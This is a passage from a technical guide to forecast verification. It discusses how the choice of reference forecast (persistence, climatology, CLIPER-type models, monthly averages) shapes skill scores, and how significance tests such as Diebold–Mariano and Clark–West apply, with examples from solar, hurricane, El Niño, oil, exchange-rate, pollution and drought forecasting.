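When the autocorrelation is very high or very low, the more accurate of persistence and the long-term mean is almost as hard to beat as the blend of the two. At an autocorrelation of 0.5, persistence and the mean are equally accurate, and the blend has a skill score of 0.25 against either. A model that scores 0.30 against either would score only 0.07 against the blend. At an autocorrelation of 0.9, a model that scores 0.30 against persistence would still score 0.26 against the blend.

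Solar forecasters have gone furthest in adopting Murphy's reference forecast. In *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019), Dazhi Yang used climatology, persistence and the blend of the two to make hourly forecasts for the next day, over one year, at 32 sites around the world. Yang recommended the blend as the standard, to avoid exaggerating skill. In *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* (2020), Yang, Alessandrini and 31 co-authors recommended that the whole field report skill by root mean squared error (RMSE) relative to the blend.

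*Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks* (2022) compared several benchmarks for hourly and ten-minute forecasts in a region with moderately variable sunlight. The blend was the best choice at both time scales. Its error was almost as low as that of a linear combination of several recent readings, so a more elaborate benchmark would have reduced the error only slightly there.

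*A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score* (2022) finds that the choice of reference significantly changes published scores, and that scores have risen by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points a year. At an autocorrelation of 0.5, a model whose RMSE is 20 per cent below that of persistence is only 7.6 per cent below the blend of persistence and climatology. Switching the reference from persistence to the blend would therefore lower the model's score by 12.4 percentage points, equal to seven to ten years of reported progress.

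Forecasters still use several references. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, a review from November 2026, lists persistence, climatology and what solar forecasters call "smart persistence", which repeats the last share of clear-sky sunlight. It also lists a stronger reference, a chain of physical models that converts a weather forecast into a forecast of solar panel output. A solar skill score of 30 per cent can mean very different things depending on which of these the forecaster used.

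### Hurricanes and El Niño

Repeating a hurricane's last position would be a poor reference forecast because hurricanes move. The US National Hurricane Center instead measures its track forecasts against CLIPER5, a statistical model that uses information such as a storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no data on the surrounding atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the error of the official forecasts was 52 per cent lower than CLIPER5's at 12 hours and 72 per cent lower at two days (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*).

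The accuracy of the reference forecast also depends on its inputs. CLIPER5 can start from the estimates of the storm's position and motion that forecasters had at the time, or from the corrected record that analysts compile afterwards. The corrected record gives substantially lower errors, which would make the official forecasts look less skilful than they were. The centre therefore scores real-time forecasts against CLIPER5 run on the real-time estimates when it has the data.

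Critics have argued that CLIPER5 is a poor measure of how hard a storm is to forecast, and that a consensus of weather models would be a better baseline, particularly for judging human forecasters. The centre replied with an unpublished study of 1990 to 2009, in which CLIPER5's average error explained 67 per cent of the year-to-year variance in official track errors one day ahead, 40 per cent at three days and 23 per cent at five. This is good evidence for using CLIPER5 as the baseline for one-day forecasts, but weak evidence for using it at five days. Cangialosi and colleagues also concede that it is probably less useful for judging forecasts of a single storm.

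El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, has a similar reference. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, combined the latest departure from normal, its recent trend and climatology into a statistical model, ENSO-CLIPER. They left out any physics on purpose, so that nobody could credit the model with understanding the ocean. The table gives the share of variance in sea temperature that ENSO-CLIPER and persistence explained in one region of the Pacific, for the most predictable starting dates:

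| Seasons ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENSO-CLIPER | 92% | 85% | 64% | 41% | 36% | 24% | 24% | 28% |
| Persistence | 92% | 77% | 50% | 17% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 17% |

Persistence and ENSO-CLIPER explain equal shares of the variance at the shortest lead, but three seasons ahead ENSO-CLIPER explains more than twice as much as persistence. A model that explained 30 per cent of the variance at that lead would look skilful against persistence but not against ENSO-CLIPER.

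The very strong El Niño of 1997–98 tested the forecasters' models, and it began after ENSO-CLIPER's training data ended in 1994. Landsea and Knaff (2000) found that the models' forecasts of the event up to eight months ahead were no better than ENSO-CLIPER's, and concluded that they were "not skillful".

### Monthly averages of oil prices

Economists who forecast the price of oil usually predict its monthly average, adjusted for inflation. Their usual reference has been the previous month's average, which is already out of date when that month ends. If the price fell steadily during that month, the last daily price is well below the average, so a forecaster can tell without any theory of the oil market that the next month's average will probably be lower too.

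We can calculate the size of the advantage if daily prices follow a random walk in which the price change over a month has variance V. A price change that comes a fraction u of the way through next month affects only the rest of that month, so it moves the monthly average by 1 − u times its size. The average of (1 − u)² over the month is 1/3, so repeating the last daily price has an MSE of V/3.

Repeating last month's average misses the same future changes, and also part of last month's changes. A change that came a fraction u of the way through last month is fully included in the last daily price, but the monthly average includes only 1 − u of it. The missing fraction is u, and the average of u² is again 1/3. The MSE is therefore 2V/3, twice that of repeating the last daily price.

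Each extra month of horizon adds V to both errors, so the skill of the last daily price against last month's average is

(1/3) / (h − 1/3) = 1/(3h − 1), for a horizon of h months.

| Months ahead | MSE, last month's average | MSE, last daily price | Apparent skill | Ratio of RMSEs | Ratio in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67V | 0.33V | 50% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.67V | 2.33V | 12.5% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
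| 6 | 5.67V | 5.33V | 5.9% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 11.67V | 11.33V | 2.9% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A forecast with no foresight therefore shows 50 per cent skill at one month and about 3 per cent at twelve. The last column comes from simulated random walks in *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper. The simulated months have 21 trading days, whereas the formula assumes that prices change continuously. For 21 days the exact ratio is 0.73, which corresponds to an MSE about 46 per cent lower.

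Even a forecaster who has only the monthly averages can beat the usual reference. Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging a random walk makes changes in the average partly predictable, because successive monthly changes have a correlation of about 0.25. Making full use of this correlation lowers the MSE by about 7 per cent, from 0.67V to 0.62V. That is still almost twice the MSE of using the last daily price as the forecast, though an economist might report the reduction as a modest success.

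*The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (2020), a Bank of Canada working paper by Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden, compared established forecasting models with a no-change forecast that repeats the price at the end of the month. Only forecasts based on oil futures significantly beat this benchmark, and only at horizons beyond six months. The older models improved considerably when they were estimated with closing prices instead of averages, but they still did not significantly beat the benchmark.

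Conlon, Cotter and Eyiah-Donkor (2023) separately reached a similar conclusion by changing the target instead of the reference. They combined the forecasts of several models. For monthly average oil prices, the combinations had a significantly lower MSE than the no-change forecast at every horizon up to 24 months, but for end-of-month prices they had no significant advantage. At short horizons, one would expect this result if most of the earlier success came from averaging prices over the month.

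The problem is at least as common in research on exchange rates. Meese and Rogoff avoided it for individual currencies by forecasting end-of-month rates, but used monthly averages for the trade-weighted dollar because nobody had a daily series. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* surveys 19 papers that forecast average trade-weighted exchange rates and 18 that forecast average rates between two currencies. It finds none that used the last daily rate as the reference.

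The paper's own forecasts show how much the choice of reference matters. One month ahead, its best model for ordinary exchange rates between two currencies had a significantly lower squared error than last month's average in 80 per cent of countries. The same model's error was significantly lower than that of the last daily rate in 4 per cent of countries, about what chance would produce at the 5 per cent level. For trade-weighted rates adjusted for inflation, the best model was still significantly more accurate than the last daily rate in 56 per cent of countries.

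Models estimated from monthly averages had made the weak reference seem hard to beat. When forecasting inflation-adjusted exchange rates between two currencies one month ahead, these models typically had the same RMSE as the reference, because both relied on the same out-of-date averages. Models estimated from end-of-month data typically had an RMSE 12 per cent lower.

For a noisy series such as quarterly inflation, an average of recent values can be a stronger reference forecast than the latest reading, as in the earlier example.

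### Rain and rare events

For yes-or-no forecasts, evaluators often use random guessing as the reference. *The Potential Impact of Using Persistence as a Reference Forecast* (Mittermaier, 2008) compared random guessing with persistence as references for the UK Met Office's 2006 forecasts of rain, cloud and visibility. The choice of reference affected how good the forecasts appeared, and persistence was harder to beat overall.

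An example shows why. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days in two towns, and that forecasters in both predict rain on 30 per cent of days and are right 80 per cent of the time. In one town the weather is changeable, and in the other it comes in long wet and dry spells:

| | Changeable weather | Long spells |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a wet day follows a wet day | 40% | 60% |
| Random guesses that are correct | 58% | 58% |
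| Persistence forecasts that are correct | 64% | 76% |
| Skill against guessing | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Skill against persistence | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Using persistence as the reference shows how little the forecasters add in the town with long spells. But it also makes the skill score depend on how settled the weather was, which Mittermaier considers a drawback. In a changeable place, a month of unusually settled weather could lower the score even if the forecasts were as accurate as usual.

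Persistence can also be too easy to beat. If an event happens at random on 1 per cent of days, repeating yesterday's outcome is wrong on about 2 per cent of days, while never forecasting the event is wrong on 1 per cent. In *Persistency as a reference in determining rare event forecasting skill*, Odak and Pasaric (2014) ask whether persistence is a suitable reference for rare events and test it on forecasts of daily rainfall.

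### References for probability forecasts

A forecast that gives a probability distribution needs a reference that also gives one. Solar forecasters often use a persistence ensemble, which treats a set of recent readings as equally likely outcomes. Researchers build it differently, for example with different numbers of readings, which makes their skill scores hard to compare.

Le Gal La Salle, David and Lauret (2021), in *A new climatology reference model to benchmark probabilistic solar forecasts*, want a reference that depends only on a site's historical record. The simplest is a single distribution of all past sunlight readings, which is much too easy to beat because it ignores the time of day and the season. Another existing reference uses a separate distribution for each hour of the day. Le Gal La Salle and colleagues propose grouping past readings by how much sunlight a clear sky would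 have delivered. In tests at 20 sites, their version outperformed the single distribution and was a workable alternative to the hourly one.

They argue that zero skill should mean the best possible use of historical observations, and that only improvement on that should count as skill. At short horizons, a climatological distribution falls well short of this standard because it ignores the latest reading. If the values are normally distributed and the autocorrelation is 0.9, a distribution centred on damped persistence has a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) 56 per cent lower than climatology's, so a forecaster measured against climatology could get that much skill from the last value alone. The reference used by Le Gal La Salle and colleagues does make skill scores easier to compare, because its own score is nearly the same whatever the horizon or test period.

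### Tuning for one measure and scoring on another

A reference can also be weak because it minimizes a different error measure from the one used to score the forecasts. The mean of the possible outcomes minimizes squared error, while the median minimizes absolute error. In the earlier example of products that sell nothing on 60 per cent of days and ten units on the rest, the mean is 4 and the median is 0. Always forecasting 4 has a mean absolute error (MAE) of 4.8, and always forecasting 0 has an MAE of 4. Someone who forecasts the median and uses the mean as the reference therefore gets an MAE skill of 17 per cent, even though both forecasts are the same every day.

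Mayer and Yang examine the opposite case, in which the mismatch makes the model look worse. Solar forecasters usually choose the weights of the blend to minimize MSE, and the field's recommended score uses RMSE. A forecast tuned for MAE is then at a disadvantage, because its forecaster was not trying to minimize RMSE.

Mayer and Yang measured the disadvantage with 32,400 versions of a model that converts weather forecasts into solar power, each run over a full year. Potential skill, in the last column, is the score a forecast would get after the best linear recalibration for squared error:

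| Forecast | Actual RMSE skill | Potential RMSE skill |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for MSE | 36.13% | 36.42% |
| Tuned for MAE | 33.65% | 36.07% |

Recalibration shrinks the gap between the two versions from about 2.5 percentage points to 0.35. The two were nearly equally informative, and most of the apparent difference came from what their forecasters had aimed for. The lowest actual skill of any version was 27.26 per cent, so a gap of 2.5 points could easily have influenced which one a researcher preferred.

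The potential score requires only the correlation r between forecast and outcome, and the autocorrelation:

potential RMSE skill = 1 − √((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ(h)²)).

With r = 0.9 and ρ(h) = 0.6, the potential score is 0.46. Because correlation ignores bias, a forecast that was always 100 watts per square metre too high would get the same potential score as one with the bias removed, although it would badly mislead a grid operator who relied on it. Mayer and Yang therefore present the score as a measure of what a forecast could achieve after correction.

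Another solution is to score MAE-tuned forecasts on MAE, against a blend whose weights also minimize MAE. That comparison is fair, but the resulting skill scores can't be compared with those based on RMSE. No single measure suits every user. Mayer and Yang note that China's regional power grids penalize errors in solar forecasts under four different schemes.

### When the reference is itself a model

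The blend is itself a small model, since its weights have to be estimated from data. When the record is short, estimation error can cancel the blend's advantage over persistence, as with the autoregression discussed earlier. Persistence is then the more accurate naive forecast and, by the usual principle, the better reference.

An evaluator can also set the weights with hindsight, using the test data. *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (2020) defends this for a related benchmark, which averages recent readings and uses whichever number of readings works best at each horizon. The evaluator computes it once, to assess other forecasts, so it doesn't matter that nobody could have issued it at the time. Hindsight does give the reference a small unfair advantage, about 2/T of the MSE for two coefficients and T observations. This is negligible for a year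 of hourly data but about 4 per cent for 52 weekly values.

ENSO-CLIPER is a more serious case. It selects its inputs from 14 candidates, including sea temperatures in other parts of the Pacific, as Lloyd-Hughes, Saunders and Rockett describe in *A Consolidated CLIPER Model for Improved August–September ENSO Prediction Skill* (2004). A candidate has to pass a significance test, and a larger set of inputs has to explain at least 2.5 per cent more variance than a smaller one. Lloyd-Hughes and colleagues averaged 18 variants of the model and got better forecasts of late-summer conditions two to six months ahead. If research can keep improving a "no-skill" forecast, there is no natural boundary between a reference and a competitor. Evaluators have to decide what counts as a reference, and should do so before they see the results.

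### Does persistence have zero skill?

The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research describes persistence, chance and climatology as generally unskilled forecasts, and attributes skill only to the "smarts" of the forecasting system. The objection is that persistence is part of what a good forecaster knows. Someone who expects an El Niño to last through the winter because such events usually do is using knowledge of the climate and will often be right.

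The 1997–98 El Niño illustrates both positions. National weather centres correctly anticipated many of its effects half a year ahead, partly because El Niño tends to persist into the northern winter and peak then. Landsea and Knaff accept this but still describe the forecasts of the event itself as not skilful. They treat usefulness and skill as separate, so a forecast can have either without the other. Cangialosi and colleagues make a similar concession in a footnote about CLIPER5, where they note that giving the "no-skill" model its starting data properly takes some expertise.

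Much of this dispute is about wording. The zero point of a skill score is a convention, as Friedman said of the naive models in economics, and a forecast that is only as accurate as persistence may still be very accurate. But a farmer who reads that El Niño forecasts have "no skill" may ignore a warning worth acting on, so it is clearer to say that the forecasts are "no more accurate than ENSO-CLIPER".

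### A common reference or the forecast in use

Studies are easier to compare if they all use the same reference, but the most accurate reference can vary: persistence may be best at one site or horizon and climatology at another. A weighted blend of the two reduces this conflict because the rule stays the same while the weights adapt to each series' autocorrelation. The blend is not the best naive forecast for every series, however. Four days ahead, for example, it would miss the solar wind's 27-day cycle unless it also included the value from 27 days before the target date.

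Someone deciding whether to switch to a new forecast needs to know whether it beats the one they already use, and skill against a simple reference can obscure this. In 2025, the National Hurricane Center's official track error two days ahead was 28 per cent of the error of CLIPER5, a simple reference forecast, which gives a skill score of 72 per cent. A new model with an error 5 per cent lower than the official one would raise the score only to about 73.4 per cent. This choice arose in 2025, when Google DeepMind's forecasts were slightly more accurate than the official ones from 12 to 72 hours ahead.

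An evaluator can use both kinds of reference. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015) scores a set of weather-model runs that forecast sunlight against climatology, and then against a single control run of the same model. The first comparison measures the skill of the whole system, and the second measures how much accuracy the additional runs add.

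## Testing whether a gain over persistence is real

A model can beat persistence by luck, especially in a short test where the sign of the skill score depends on a few dates. The standard check is the Diebold–Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. It compares the average gap between two forecasts' errors with the gap chance could plausibly produce.

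### The Diebold–Mariano test

The test has four steps:

1. For each date, subtract the model's loss (usually its squared error) from that of persistence. The result, d(t), is positive when the model did better.
2. Average the differences over all n dates.
3. Estimate their long-run variance V, which is their ordinary variance plus twice the sum of their autocovariances, V = γ(0) + 2γ(1) + 2γ(2) + …
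4. Divide the average by its standard error, √(V/n).

If the two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, the statistic is roughly normal with a variance of 1, so it falls outside ±1.96 by chance only about 5 per cent of the time.

Suppose the average difference is 0.12 over 100 dates, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the differences are independent, the standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05 and the statistic is 2.4, which is significant. Now suppose instead that they follow a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.6. Good and bad spells then last for several dates, and the long-run variance is

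V = 0.25 × (1 + 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 1.

The 100 dates carry only as much information as 25 independent ones, so the standard error doubles to 0.1 and the statistic falls to 1.2. Chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero 23 per cent of the time.

Even without autocorrelation, small gains take a lot of data to confirm. If a model's predicted changes are the right size on average and it removes a small share S of the mean squared error of persistence, the test statistic averages about √(nS)/2, where n is the number of dates. For an 80 per cent chance of exceeding 1.96, nS has to be about 31, which requires about 3,100 dates for a gain of 1 per cent and 630 for a gain of 5 per cent.

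Sitaula and Opitz compared their averaged network forecast of the S&P 500 with persistence over 966 test days and got a test statistic of 1.15 in favour of persistence (p = 0.25). They conclude that the test set is too small to show a difference. However, their figures give a 95 per cent range for the network's MSE from about 1.5 per cent below that of persistence to 5.6 per cent above it, so a large gain is unlikely. A gain of 1 per cent remains possible, but a test of this length would usually not detect it.

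### Why the differences are often autocorrelated

Successive forecasts for several steps ahead overlap. 12-month forecasts made in January and February share eleven months of unexpected changes, so on a random walk their persistence errors have a correlation of 11/12. If the changes are normally distributed, this overlap makes the long-run variance of the squared errors about eight times their ordinary variance. The differences between the model's and persistence's squared errors may be less autocorrelated, since the same unexpected changes affect both and partly cancel.

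For an ideal forecast h steps ahead, errors made h or more steps apart are uncorrelated, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) notes. Many evaluators therefore stop the sum in V at lag h − 1. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation, does this and then multiplies the statistic by a small-sample correction:

√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n).

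With 100 dates and a horizon of 12, the factor is 0.88, so a statistic of 2.1 becomes 1.86.

But persistence is not an ideal forecast for a stationary series, and its errors can remain autocorrelated beyond that cut-off. For the autoregression with a coefficient of 0.95, the errors of two 12-step persistence forecasts made 12 steps apart have a correlation of −0.23. The first forecast predicts the same value that the second repeats, so if that value is unusually high, the first forecast tends to be too low and the second too high. A seasonal cycle has a stronger effect. Forecasts that repeat this month's temperature for next month will be too low all spring and too high all autumn.

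Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated what happens to the test in such cases. One of their two forecasts was biased and the other ignored a useful predictor. They set the bias so that the two forecasts had either the same MSE or MSEs that differed by 1. Making the predictor more autocorrelated made the loss differences more autocorrelated too. The table shows how often a 5 per cent test on 100 dates found a significant difference:

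| Autocorrelation of the predictor | Equal forecasts, 3 lags in V | Unequal forecasts, 3 lags | Equal forecasts, all lags | Unequal forecasts, all lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 99.5% | 4.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 87.1% | 4.7% | 62.9% |
| 0.75 | 9.8% | 33.6% | 6.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.99 | 76.0% | 75.5% | 44.1% | 43.9% |

At 0.9 and above, the test found a difference at least as often when there was none as when there was one. Some loss of power is unavoidable, because the differences become noisier while the true gap stays at 1. The false alarms come from underestimating V and could in principle be prevented.

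Using more lags reduces the false alarms, provided the critical values allow for the extra uncertainty in V, as those in the table do. Another version of the test estimates V from the slowest cycles in the loss differences, and its threshold rises from 1.96 to 4.30 if the evaluator uses only the slowest one. Neither version solves the problem when dependence is very strong. Coroneo and Iacone therefore advise first checking the loss differences for random-walk behaviour, for example with a unit-root test. If the check doesn't rule it out, a significant Diebold–Mariano result may be spurious.

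Coroneo and Iacone's example with real data shows the opposite error. They forecast euro-area inflation for 44 quarters with a first-order autoregression and with the average of the past ten years. One quarter ahead, the autoregression's MSE was 86 per cent lower (0.135 against 0.970). The loss differences had an autocorrelation of 0.85, and the statistic from the slow-cycle method ranged from 1.74 to 3.67, depending on how many cycles went into V. It was significant at the 5 per cent level only for the two settings that they discard as unreliable, although the difference was significant in the version with all lags.

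A poor reference forecast can be harder to beat by a statistically significant margin than a good one, because its errors keep the same sign for years. Persistence is less prone to this at one step than a long-run average, because it follows the series when the level moves. It loses that advantage at long horizons.

A block bootstrap also allows for autocorrelation. The evaluator cuts the loss differences into blocks of consecutive dates, draws blocks at random with replacement until the new series is as long as the old one, and recalculates the average. The spread of the averages over thousands of repetitions estimates the standard error. In the example with a coefficient of 0.6, blocks of 10 dates would give a standard error of about 0.09, closer to the correct 0.10 than the 0.05 from resampling single dates. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to draw from,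 and 100 dates contain only five blocks of 20. If the data come from many weather stations, each block should keep all the stations together, because neighbouring stations share the same weather.

### When persistence is a special case of the model

A regression that predicts the next change is equivalent to persistence if all its coefficients are zero. If its inputs are useless, the true coefficients are zero but the estimates are not, so the regression adds noise to the forecast and should be less accurate than persistence on average. Lower accuracy than persistence is therefore weak evidence that the inputs are useless.

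Write D for the actual change and G for the predicted one, as before. The loss difference is

d = D² − (D − G)² = 2 × D × G − G².

If changes are unpredictable, D × G averages zero and d averages minus the mean of G². Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, correct for this by adding G² back:

adjusted d = D² − [(D − G)² − G²] = 2 × D × G.

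The evaluator averages the adjusted differences and divides the average by its standard error. Only a positive result counts as evidence for the model, so the 5 per cent threshold is 1.645. The Clark–West test tests only whether the average of D × G is above zero, but a model beats persistence only if that average is more than half the average of G², as shown earlier.

Clark and West tested the correction on simulated monthly changes that were unpredictable. They forecast the changes with a useless, slow-moving predictor, re-estimating the regression each month on the latest 120 months. Persistence had the lower MSE over 144 months in 90 per cent of the simulations. The Diebold–Mariano test should have rejected the null hypothesis in 10 per cent of simulations but did so in only 0.3 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent for the adjusted test.

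They then made the predictor about as useful as interest rates seem to be for exchange rates. Over 240 months, the ordinary test detected this predictability in 9 per cent of simulations and the adjusted test in 61 per cent. Persistence still had the lower MSE in 47 per cent of the simulations, even though the changes were predictable.

Clark and West also forecast monthly changes in the dollar's exchange rate from the difference in interest rates, using data up to October 2003:

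| Currency | MSE of persistence | MSE of the model | Diebold–Mariano statistic | Clark–West statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian dollar | 2.36 | 2.32 | 0.54 | 1.78 |
| Yen | 11.32 | 11.55 | −0.52 | 1.24 |
| Swiss franc | 12.27 | 12.33 | −0.13 | 1.88 |
| Pound | 9.73 | 10.16 | −1.27 | 0.03 |

For the Swiss franc, the model did worse than persistence but passed the adjusted test. Its predicted changes pointed in a useful direction but were too large. The actual changes were on average 47 per cent as large as predicted, just short of the half needed to beat persistence. Cutting every predicted change to 47 per cent of its size would have lowered the MSE to 12.06, or 1.7 per cent below persistence, but nobody could have known that percentage in advance.

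The adjusted statistic is close to normal when the simple forecast is persistence, which has no coefficients to estimate, and the model uses a moving window of fixed length. If the simple forecast has estimated coefficients, the usual thresholds are only approximate. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, simulated 48 settings of this kind, and in all of them their 10 per cent test rejected a true null hypothesis between 5 and 10 per cent of the time.

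### Is there predictability, or is the forecast better?

Giacomini and White (2003) argue in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* that a test should measure the effect of estimation error, because forecasters have to use estimated coefficients. They evaluate the whole forecasting method, including the model, how it is estimated and how much past data is used. A good model with badly estimated coefficients can forecast worse than a simpler, wrong model, and the test should detect this.

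The simplest form of their approach uses the ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic without the Clark–West correction. The forecaster estimates the model on a moving window of fixed length, so the estimation error never disappears. For the Swiss franc, the statistic of −0.13 gives no reason to prefer the model's forecasts to persistence. The Clark–West statistic of 1.88 is evidence that interest rates contain some information about the franc. An economist studying currencies may care most about the Clark–West result, while a company budgeting in francs needs the Diebold–Mariano result. Describing a significant Clark–West result as "beating the random walk" confuses evidence of information with evidence of better forecasts.

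Giacomini and White also propose a conditional test of whether information available today predicts which forecast will be more accurate next time. For example, an evaluator could regress each loss difference on the previous one. If persistence tends to win again after winning once, a forecaster could switch between the two forecasts even when their average accuracy is the same.

*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the hypothesis behind the conditional test cannot be true when the forecaster uses a moving window. For example, if changes are unpredictable, persistence has the lower expected squared error on every date when the model predicts a change. The two forecasts can be equally accurate on every date only in very special cases. They can still be equally accurate on average over time, so the objection applies less strongly to the simple version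 of the test.

### Testing from many origins

A test can also mislead because of the period it covers. Many researchers fit a model once on the earlier part of a series and test it on the rest. In a rolling-origin evaluation, they instead move the forecast origin forward step by step, refit or update the model with the data available by then, and forecast again. This is closer to how a forecasting service works, and it covers more conditions.

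García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, applied both methods to daily particulate pollution in Elche, Spain. They first trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on data from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on 325 days in 2023. Its skill against persistence was between 0.23 and 0.30 at every horizon from one to seven days.

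They then repeated the test in 47 monthly rounds from 2020 to 2023, with a training period that started with 2017–2019 and grew each month. They also tested SARIMA, a seasonal version of the ARIMA models described earlier, with a weekly cycle:

| Days ahead | XGBoost, 2023 only | XGBoost, 47 rounds | SARIMA, 47 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 to 0.30 | −0.192 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.23 to 0.30 | −0.022 | positive |
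| 5 to 7 | 0.23 to 0.30 | 0.067 to 0.137 | positive, up to 0.203 |

One day ahead, XGBoost went from clearly beating persistence to clearly losing to it. SARIMA had more skill than XGBoost at all seven horizons, but the study reports no single-split result for SARIMA, so it shows a reversal only between XGBoost and persistence.

García Crespi and colleagues did not test for significance, but XGBoost failed to beat persistence one day ahead in 34 of the 47 rounds. If the rounds were independent and either forecast were equally likely to win, XGBoost would fail this often less than 0.2 per cent of the time. The rounds share training data, so the true figure is probably higher, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. SARIMA's lead of 0.027 is far too small to judge without a test.

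The reason for the reversal is less certain. The first rounds had much less training data, because the station recorded only about half the days of 2017. The years 2020–2022 may also have been harder for XGBoost than 2023. In the published pseudocode, persistence uses the reading for day t, while XGBoost uses data only up to day t − 1. If the actual program did the same, XGBoost was always a day behind, which would hurt it most at the shortest horizon. Comparing the two methods on 2023 alone, with the same starting data, would help separate these explanations.

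The study also summarizes each model by the longest horizon at which it has positive skill. XGBoost scores the maximum of seven days on this measure in both evaluations, even though it lost to persistence at the one-day horizon in the second.

### Training runs and the number of models tried

A network can also beat persistence by chance in a single training run. In the S&P 500 experiment, no network design beat persistence on average. But Sitaula and Opitz trained the single-layer versions of one network type 180 times in all, and the best run had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 52.99, just below persistence's 53.16. A paper that reported only that run would have shown the network beating persistence. A later section describes drought models whose skill changed sign between training runs.

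Training a model repeatedly doesn't replace testing it on more days. Over 30 runs, the best design's RMSE had a standard deviation of 0.31, so the standard error of its average is 0.06. The gap to persistence is about 14 times that standard error, so the design reliably loses on the 966 test days. But this is little evidence about other days, because every run was tested on the same market data. The Diebold–Mariano statistic of 1.15 measures the uncertainty about other days. A useful report gives both the spread between runs and a test across dates.

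Trying many models creates the same problem as trying many runs. Suppose 20 models are no better than persistence, and a researcher tests each at the 5 per cent level, counting only wins. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent by 20 returns the overall risk to about 5 per cent and raises the threshold from 1.645 to 2.81. This is stricter than necessary when the models make similar errors. A block bootstrap can account for the similarity by resampling the same dates for all the models and recording how large the best model's lead would be if none were better than persistence.

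The count should include every choice the researcher made after seeing test results, such as the horizon, the error measure and the test period. Rossi and Inoue (2012) warn in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* that trying several estimation window lengths and reporting the best can produce a false gain, while committing to one length can miss real predictability. They propose tests that cover a wide range of lengths at once.

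A simpler safeguard is to choose the model on one stretch of data and test it once on a later stretch that wasn't used to choose it. Even then, a statistically significant gain shows only that the model beat the reference forecast it was compared with. That may mean little if the reference is out of date, as a monthly average of oil prices can be.

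## What a skill score can hide, and what to report beside it

A skill score against persistence can be high because the model forecasts well or because persistence forecasts badly. Drought forecasts for Bangladesh provide examples of both.

### Three drought indices

Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence*, forecast SPEI, a drought index, one to three months ahead for the country's eight divisions. SPEI measures how far total rainfall minus potential evaporation over the past 3, 6 or 12 months is from normal for the time of year. Its long-run average is 0 and its standard deviation 1. They count any month at −1 or below as a drought month.

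They trained five models on data from 1980 to 2018 and tested them on the 72 months from 2019 to 2024, which gives 576 test cases across the eight divisions. One model was XGBoost, the decision-tree method from the Elche pollution test. The other four were neural networks. One was a CNN, which detects short patterns in the recent record. Another was a Bi-LSTM, which processes the record forwards and backwards, and the last two were hybrids. They trained every model five times. For forecasts two and three months ahead, they kept only XGBoost and one network per index.

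One month ahead, the chosen networks had these average scores, including the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), or skill against the test-period average:

| Index | Network | NSE of the network | NSE of persistence | Skill against persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month | CNN-BiLSTM | 0.595 | 0.315 | 0.408 |
| 6-month | Bi-LSTM | 0.717 | 0.565 | 0.350 |
| 12-month | CNN | 0.872 | 0.850 | 0.148 |

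The 12-month forecasts were the most accurate and had the least skill. Two successive 12-month totals share eleven months, so repeating the last value is already a good forecast. If the monthly amounts were independent and equally variable, a total over k months would have an autocorrelation of 1 − h/k at horizon h. On a stationary series the NSE of persistence is 2ρ(h) − 1, so the published scores can be turned into autocorrelations and compared with that rule:

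| Index | 1 month ahead: rule, actual | 2 months ahead: rule, actual | 3 months ahead: rule, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.33, 0.31 | 0, 0.01 |
| 6-month | 0.83, 0.78 | 0.67, 0.56 | 0.50, 0.33 |
| 12-month | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.75, 0.73 |

The memory of the 3-month and 12-month indices therefore comes almost entirely from how they are calculated. The 6-month index's memory decays faster than the rule predicts, perhaps because most of the year's rain falls between June and September, so a few months dominate the total.

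### The highest skill in the study, and no droughts caught

Three months ahead, a 3-month total has no months in common with the latest one. The scores at that horizon were:

| Forecast | RMSE | NSE | Skill against persistence | Drought months caught, of 119 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.388 | −0.989 | 0 | 22 | 112 |
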